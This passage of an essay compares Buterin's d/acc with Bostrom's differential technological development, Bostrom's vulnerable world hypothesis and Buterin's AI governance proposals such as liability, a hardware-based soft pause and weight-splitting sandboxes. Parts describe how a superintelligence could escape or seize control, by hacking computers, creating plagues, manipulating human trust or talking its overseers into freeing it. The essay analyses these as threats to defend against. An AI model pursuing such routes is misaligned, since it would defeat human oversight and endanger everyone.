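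The last example is geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. In 2019 Bostrom warned against forms of it that would "empower random individuals to unilaterally make drastic alterations" to the climate, a narrower position than Nielsen's claim that he treated geoengineering as obviously offensive. Many people see geoengineering as possible protection against climate change, but Alan Robock, an expert on the effects of particles in the stratosphere, has warned that it might disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten food supplies. Buterin's 2023 essay names it among the human inventions that might preserve life on Earth as the sun grows brighter. The case is awkward for d/acc because a cheap method that anyone could use would spread power very widely, and that would make it dangerous.

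Nielsen doubts that DTD is defined well enough to be a useful category. He finds it easy to classify some existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, but the term is supposed to help people judge the long-run effects of new ones. He worries that funders who rely on it may create more problems than they solve. He advises re-evaluating each line of work regularly, with independent judgments from diverse sources, and studying which past technologies had surprising effects.

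That advice is sensible, but the examples weaken the category less than he suggests. Three of them (the retaliatory force, the missile shield and the withheld vaccine) cause trouble because the technology protects one side in a conflict and leaves the other exposed. A funder can avoid much of that trouble by asking whether a technology would still be welcome if every rival had it too. Air filters pass this test easily. Brain-computer interfaces and geoengineering remain difficult, because their users could harm people even if everyone had access.

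### Buterin's replies

Buterin conceded in 2023 that some technologies "could fall on both sides of the spectrum". He compared the word "defense" to "freedom", which people find useful even though they disagree about whether high taxes reduce freedom. He classified nuclear weapons as favoring offense, and nuclear power as helping people flourish but neutral between offense and defense.

A loosely defined category is also easy to exploit. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he had some sympathy with the worry that accelerationists would present whatever they were building as the defensive version. In Ethereum, he had seen people respond to his blog posts with "10% change of behaviour" and otherwise redescribe what they were already doing. He thought any ideology had this problem, which is true, but it matters more for a program whose main instruction is to build certain things and leave others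 alone.

Buterin is most wary of the label "defensive" for military technology. Ukraine had destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet very cheaply and without a navy, so he saw the appeal of making every island impossible to attack. But his warning about Ukraine and Gaza applied to such defenses too. In *d/acc* he added that the last half-century of biosecurity shows that militaries are willing to do scary things and prone to mistakes.

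Buterin prefers technologies that help people survive when infrastructure fails. His model is Starlink, the satellite internet service, which keeps people connected with much less equipment on the ground. He would like something similar for electricity and food, such as independent solar power in every village. In his view, most deaths in a serious nuclear war would come from the collapse of supply chains, so local production could save a great many people. Technologies like these are easier to call defensive than weapons are, but the argument about missile shields still applies in a weaker form, because a country that expected to survive a nuclear war might be more willing to risk one.

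In the same interview, Wiblin raised a broader objection from the cryptographer Wei Dai, who argued that AI will probably speed up research in every direction and that a single field that favors attackers might be enough to cause human extinction. Buterin answered that one such field "isn't a failure condition", because fields that favor defense can compensate. Cannons made castles useless, but he did not think it clear that warfare as a whole favors attackers more today than it did 1,000 years ago. He added that conditions may be fairly favorable to defenders once technology reaches its limits, but sudden jumps on the way there could still be very dangerous.

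The cannon example supports Buterin on ordinary war, in which a country can lose its castles and later find other ways to defend itself. It supports him much less on the dangers that led Bostrom to propose DTD. If one successful attack can kill everyone, strong defenses in other fields make up for a weak one only if they block that attack. Secure computers might stop an AI that needs to hack its way to power, but they would not stop a plague that was already spreading.

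### When investment changes the balance

Buterin and Nielsen both discuss whether a given technology favors attack or defense. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how this balance changes as both sides invest more. They built simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both, increasing investment favors the attacker when investment is low and the defender once it is high enough.

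*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* traces the software result to two facts. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not found and fixed, whereas the defender has to find them all. But a fixed system has only a finite number of flaws. A simplified example makes the logic easier to follow. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p, which rises as both spend more. A flaw is usable if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker ends up with at least one usable flaw is

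1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

If each side finds 1 percent of the flaws on average, this chance is about 9 percent. If each finds 50 percent, the chance rises to 94 percent, because the attacker finds several flaws and the defender misses about half of them. If each finds 99 percent, the chance falls back to 9 percent, because the defender has fixed almost all the flaws.

A fixed label such as "defensive" therefore cannot be right for a tool that finds flaws, because the same improvement helps attackers early on and defenders later. Someone following DTD might reasonably want to delay the improvement in the first phase and speed it up in the second, and would need to know when one phase gives way to the other. The model also assumes a fixed system, while real developers keep adding code and, with it, new flaws. Funders can more easily influence who searches first. Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024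 that if everyone had an extremely capable bug finder, developers would run it before releasing their code, and the end result could plausibly be software without bugs.

Wiblin suggested in that conversation that the argument may not carry over to biology. Software owners can fix a weakness as soon as someone finds it, but nobody can quickly change the human body to resist a new pathogen. This is another reason to favor air filters, which stop much of the virus before anyone breathes it in.

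A more general objection is that offense is physically easier than defense. One reader who largely shared Buterin's outlook argued in 2025 that blowing up a region of space has always been easier than keeping it in order and protecting it from explosions. On this view, countries have mostly stayed safe by threatening to retaliate, and few defenses can physically stop an attack and cost less than the attack. If this is right, much of what people call defense resembles Nielsen's second-strike force, which d/acc can hardly recommend.

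The objection is strong for bombs and fixed targets. It is weaker elsewhere, because an attacker usually has to do something more specific than create disorder. A virus, for example, has to reach a new host before a filter catches it. Encryption is the best counterexample, since a computer can instantly scramble a message that an attacker without the key might need an impossibly long time to read. That protection depends on mathematics, and it would fail if someone found a faster way to break the encryption.

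### Cybersecurity in 2026

The argument about bug finders became much less hypothetical in 2026. On May 18 Buterin published an essay, "A shallow dive into formal verification". Formal verification uses mathematical proofs, with each step checked by computer, to show that a program has certain properties. *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer* (Inabinet, 2026) reports that Buterin argued AI would help make it one of the most important tools in cybersecurity, when most discussion was about how AI makes flaws easier to find. Some security researchers feared that AI-generated software would become too complex for anyone to trust, but Buterin thought AI could help developers remove flaws faster than attackers could exploit them.

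Kumar, in *AI + Formal Verification*, explains that this would let programmers write highly optimized low-level code, which is fast but hard for people to check, and prove that it does the same thing as a simpler high-level description. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin* (2026) reports that the evm-asm and Arklib projects were already applying the method to core parts of Ethereum. Buterin also proposed concentrating the effort on a "secure core" of the systems that people most need to trust. Formal verification suits d/acc well because users can check a proof without trusting the company or the AI that wrote the program.

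Buterin called formal verification "not a panacea" (quoted in Tradebytes, 2026). A proof covers only the properties that someone thought to specify. If developers prove that a payment system never creates money by mistake but forget to specify who may withdraw it, a thief could still empty the accounts.

In the same year, AI systems became able to find serious flaws and break into hardened test networks without human help, which is strong evidence that AI helps attackers. It is harder to tell whether the overall balance favors attackers or defenders, because most statistics describe the defenses of individual organizations. Aspen Digital, a technology policy group, looked for reductions in threats, vulnerabilities and the consequences of attacks. Its research suggests that defenders may finally be making progress, especially in software security.

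These findings are compatible because AI can make every attacker more capable while the best-defended software becomes harder to break. Organizations that are slow to update then face the greater danger. Buterin's argument is therefore most convincing for new, carefully written systems and least so for the old software that much of the world still runs on. Funding better tools will not be enough unless someone also pays to install the results.

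By October, Buterin was also warning that advances in AI could weaken the cryptography that protects digital assets, encrypted communications and blockchains (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). Verified code doesn't protect against this, because a program can implement an encryption method perfectly and still expose its users if an AI discovers how to solve the underlying mathematical problem. The only remedy then is to move everyone to a different method before attackers make the same discovery.

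## Surveillance and superintelligence: where the two proposals part

Moving everyone to a new encryption method works only if a stronger method exists. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asked what would happen if a dangerous technology had no such remedy. This led him to consider mass surveillance, which he had already wanted to speed up in 2002. Buterin quotes the paper as a warning.

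### When defenses are not enough

Bostrom imagines a history in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but physicists learned that only later. In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard cannot persuade many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret, and Bostrom expects it to get out before long. In his optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, and governments confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot.

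Bostrom generalizes from this story to the vulnerable world hypothesis. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly condemn. The world also has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it.

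If nuclear weapons were easy to make, the few people willing to cause mass destruction would devastate civilization. Bostrom thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would mean over 8,000 people today. Other vulnerabilities require no unusual motives. A new weapon might strongly reward whichever state struck first, or many people might each gain a little from doing something that causes catastrophic damage in total, as in a much worse version of global warming. A technology might also carry a hidden risk that its developers discover too late.

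DTD helps if a defense is possible and people can build it in time. But there may never be an affordable defense against nuclear explosions, and without one, delay only postpones the disaster. Reducing the number of people willing to attack would help surprisingly little. Suppose that 10,000 people would carry out an attack, and that devastating civilization might take anywhere from 1 to 10,000 of them, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents the disaster only if it takes more than 5,000. The chance of that is log 2 / log 10,000, or about 7.5 percent, which is within Bostrom's estimate of 5 to 10 percent.

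Bostrom argues that some vulnerabilities would require both of the remaining two options, preventive policing and global governance. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would have to police its own citizens closely, and the world would need a way to compel any state that refused, perhaps because it valued privacy. Policing at home would do much less to prevent war between states, so he looks to global governance for that. He suggests that stronger control at home could even make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and spreading propaganda.

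Some of the policing Bostrom discusses is mild. For example, governments could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Buterin would probably want to know who monitors the providers. But a clinic following his open-source vaccine instructions could order its DNA from one of them, so the two approaches are compatible here.

### The "freedom tag"

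The two proposals are incompatible at the other extreme, which Bostrom calls the "High-tech Panopticon". In this scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI analyzes the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only where other sensors monitor them, which includes most indoor spaces. Encryption does not protect anyone, because the authorities can see whatever people type. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output.

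Bostrom does not recommend building the surveillance system he describes. The names he uses for it sound satirical. He includes safeguards such as automatic blurring of intimate body parts and close monitoring of the officers. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government controlled by a bad ideology might permanently prevent people from trying an alternative. He regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" "offers no judgment" on whether the arguments for stronger policing and global governance outweigh those against.

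Bostrom concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives people an additional reason to want both stronger preventive policing and stronger global governance. For the purposes of the hypothesis, he would accept a single superpower able to impose order in an emergency as a form of global governance. He also doubts that governments can safely wait for a clear threat before building a surveillance system, because it would take many years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave them only hours or days. One option is to build it in advance and leave it mostly off, but he concedes that this too could make oppression more likely.

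In *d/acc*, Buterin quotes Bostrom's "freedom tag" surveillance scenario to show what defense without decentralization could become. He fairly attributes it to people who worry that extreme control may be the only solution, but he omits the scenario's safeguards and the fact that Bostrom declines to judge it. Buterin rejects the scenario because centralized power is often itself a source of risk. His examples from the Covid pandemic include coercive distancing and vaccine mandates, which he blames for a political backlash that may last for decades.

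Bostrom would accept much of Buterin's case against centralized surveillance, since he gives similar warnings himself. But showing that such surveillance is dangerous does not explain how people should survive if no other protection works.

Nielsen raised that problem within days of Buterin's 2023 essay and called it his one major concern about d/acc. He worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilization and would be trivial to make for anyone who knew how. People dealt with acid rain and the ozone hole by noticing the damage and responding, and he sees d/acc as a way to strengthen that process. A recipe for ruin might leave no time to respond. Nielsen thinks the only sensible way to govern such a recipe is probably never to learn it.

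Buterin does not address this objection in his 2025 essay. His closest reply, made to 80,000 Hours, concerns strong defenses in other fields, but it does not cover attacks that none of those defenses can block. D/acc can still leave fewer such attacks, because air filters and fast vaccines might make an otherwise ruinous virus manageable. Beyond that, its supporters can only hope that no worse technology exists. Nielsen's own answer, deliberate ignorance, may only delay a dangerous discovery, because Szilard's dilemma shows how hard it is to keep people ignorant without telling them what to avoid.

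### How soon to want superintelligence

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom favored superintelligence for much the same reason he favored surveillance, which was that it could reduce many other risks at once. He acknowledged that superintelligence had dangers of its own but thought humanity would have to face them eventually. If superintelligence came before nanotechnology, it could speed up work on protective nanomachines and so shorten the period of vulnerability. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

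Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* put more weight on preparation. It argued that the risk from superintelligence comes mainly from the transition to it, so an extra year of work on controlling such a system can make the transition safer, whereas each year that countries keep nuclear weapons adds to the risk of nuclear war. In 2019 he named AI among the technologies that might one day give states strong incentives to cause destruction.

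In a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked the narrower question of which timing would be best for people already alive, many of whom will die without the medical advances that superintelligence might bring. He found that, by this standard, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that it is often best to reach superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. His views on timing therefore depend on whose interests he counts, and they have not moved steadily toward caution.

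Buterin urged unique caution about AI from the start. In 2023 he described it as a new type of mind that might replace humans as the "apex species". He thought even a friendly superintelligence could leave people with little to do. He saw Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which many readers find attractive, as depicting machines completely in charge and humans acting as their pawns. He also doubted people could stay in control by giving orders. He asked readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old and to consider whether they could eventually talk the child into signing a paper that set them free.

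Buterin also feared what people in power would do with AI. A government can already let a protest happen, identify the participants afterward and quietly go after them. OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he worried that the same kind of technology would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country. Such a regime would have much of the power of Bostrom's panopticon without requiring anyone to wear a tag.

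Buterin therefore prefers AI that extends human minds. In 2025, he wrote that people should build AI as a tool today, then use virtual reality and brain-computer interfaces to connect it more closely to its users, and eventually create a superintelligence that combines machines and people. He argues that human feedback at each step reduces the incentive to hand high-level planning to the machine.

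The difficulty is that he also expects civilizations in which humans take a back seat to outcompete those in which humans insist on control. If so, a system that waits for human feedback may lose to one that does not. Nielsen replies that people still run chess, even though computers play it far better. That is true, but nobody gains much by letting a computer win the human championship, whereas an army or a company might gain a great deal by letting a machine make decisions.

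### Delay or monopoly

Many people who worry about AI want a single international project to build superintelligence. Buterin objected that such a project could become a minimal world government, and that people do not trust any particular body to run it. In nine Twitter polls, he asked whether people would prefer one group to monopolize AI with a ten-year head start or AI to be delayed by ten years for everyone. A majority chose the delay in every poll, whether the group was a company, a government or a multinational body, and in seven polls the margin was at least two to one.

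Nielsen had some sympathy for this result but pointed out that Buterin's followers tend to be interested in decentralized alternatives to state currencies, so one would expect them to dislike central control. The polls are weak evidence about the public, but they do suggest that many people in d/acc's natural audience would accept a long delay to prevent a monopoly.

Buterin doubts that competition among many AIs would last, because keeping power spread out within Ethereum has been hard and many markets turn into natural monopolies. If AIs can improve themselves, the strongest may pull ahead too quickly for anything to restore the balance. Nielsen is also very skeptical of relying on many competing AIs. This doubt is serious for d/acc, because it means that spreading power may fail in the field where Buterin most fears its concentration.

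### One try and little time

In Buterin's picture of progress, a civilization's next technology fixes the problems of the last, which is possible only if people survive their mistakes. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) opened a talk on the risks of superintelligence with the example of Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb tested in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout caused many deaths. Bostrom explains that they had wrongly assumed only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. They could correct the error before the next test, but a comparable error about superintelligence might leave nobody to correct it.

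Buterin proposes blocking an AI's routes to power before it tries them. People would need better cyber defense in case it hacks computers, better defenses against disease in case it creates a plague, and better ways to judge what is true in case it tries to win their trust or turn them against each other. These defenses are useful whatever happens with AI. But they cover only the routes that people have thought of, and a superintelligence is by definition likely to think of others.

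Defenses also take time to build. In 2025 Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism of his first essay came from people working on AI safety. They argued that half a century might be enough to build good defenses, but that human-level AI could be three years away and superintelligence another three. In that case, they said, the world must also slow dangerous development, through regulations that may upset powerful people. Buterin took the criticism seriously and asked which regulations he would support if superintelligence might be five years away.

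### Liability first, then a pause

Buterin starts with liability, which would let people sue over damage that an AI causes. He would hold users liable first, because they decide what the AI does. Making them pay would push developers toward what he calls "mecha suits for the human mind" and away from machines that act on their own. Because users may be poor or anonymous, he would also extend liability to companies that build AI or offer it as a service. His most original suggestion is to make owners liable for any equipment that an AI takes over while doing catastrophic harm. Owners of laboratories and data centers would then have a strong reason to secure their machines in advance.

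Buterin prefers liability partly because specific rules go out of date. SB-1047, a bill proposed in California, applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon afterward the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. He concedes that liability does not solve the problem of militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. Liability is also weak against Bostrom's worst cases. A company may accept a small chance of killing everyone because it can lose no more than it owns and no one would survive to sue it.

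If Buterin became convinced that liability was not enough, he would choose a soft pause, meaning a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. In one version, manufacturers would put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware but not in consumer devices. The hardware would run only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the signers could not approve one company's hardware and switch off another's.

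Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one body could start a pause by withholding its own. A single government would therefore find it difficult to prevent a pause, but each body could also use the threat of one as powerful leverage. Hardware made before the scheme would keep working, and a military that could make its own chips might omit the lock. Buterin expects the pause to be temporary, since whatever requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. He thinks a year or two could still be extremely valuable if the world treated it like wartime.

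The soft pause resembles Bostrom's idea of a surveillance system on standby, since both would be set up before an emergency and do little until one came. But the soft pause is much easier to reconcile with d/acc, because a dictator who took control of it could only turn off large computers, while one who took control of the surveillance system could watch everyone.

Buterin's proposal in effect adopts the part of DTD that calls for slowing dangerous technologies, but without Bostrom's exception for "responsible" countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that the United States should race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept limits on its AI hardware. Buterin answered that if limits are necessary, they should apply equally to everyone.

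### The dispute over Plan C

By late 2026, short timelines were no longer hypothetical. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) observed that AI had gone from chatbots to proving the Riemann hypothesis in two years. The essay responds to blogger Scott Alexander's criticism of SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), which calls on people who think their AI company is recklessly endangering the world to quit and explain their concerns publicly. Alexander wanted to keep open an alternative called Plan C.

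In Buterin's summary, companies that take safety seriously would first race to widen their lead over those that don't. Just before AI became dangerously superintelligent, they would agree among themselves to pause and concentrate on making one AI as safe as possible. They would release it only when their rivals were about to catch up.

Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist plans to win the AI race, because both depend on the good guys getting there first. He argues against Alexander using Alexander's own earlier distinction between asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, and symmetric ones, such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Plan C is symmetric because any company that believes in its own good intentions can follow it. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*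 (2026) reports his warning that if several did, each might treat a competitor's faster progress or weaker safeguards as a threat, and the pressure to stay ahead would reward secrecy.

Alexander replied that his first choice was a pause that included governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. In the reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander accepts that the companies might fail to agree but denies that the better side should then give up. He argues that war is evil, but that nobody should ask Ukraine to surrender unilaterally. Pace instead imagines that drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy later. Pace asks whether the government, having stopped the cartels, should reward the citizens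 or arrest them too.

Pace's comparison is closer on the point that matters most, because a superintelligence might kill its makers however good their intentions, while Ukraine's weapons are unlikely to destroy Ukraine by accident. But it puts the reader in the position of a government that can arrest both groups, a power that an employee at an AI company lacks. If no government acts, the more careful company still faces Alexander's question of whether it should drop out. The answer depends on whether its lead would allow time for safety work or just make everyone else go faster. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) sides against Alexander but thinks the practical differences are smaller than they first appear, since Alexander still supports a global pause.

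Plan C is closer to Bostrom's position than to Buterin's. It relies on a trusted group keeping its lead, as Bostrom's exception for responsible countries did in 2002, and its plan to race and then pause resembles the timing Bostrom often found best for people now alive. Buterin would rather prevent anyone from gaining a decisive lead. He proposes spreading defensive AI tools widely, and separately suggests a "transparent sandbox" that would divide a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, among several jurisdictions so that no single organization held them all. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he also wants cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight.

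Buterin is also sympathetic to companies in China and elsewhere that publish their models' weights, because open models reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people access to defensive tools. This part of his alternative fits least well with a soft pause, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Cutting off industrial hardware would slow the use of the largest open models for a while, but Buterin estimates that they might run on laptops about five years later.
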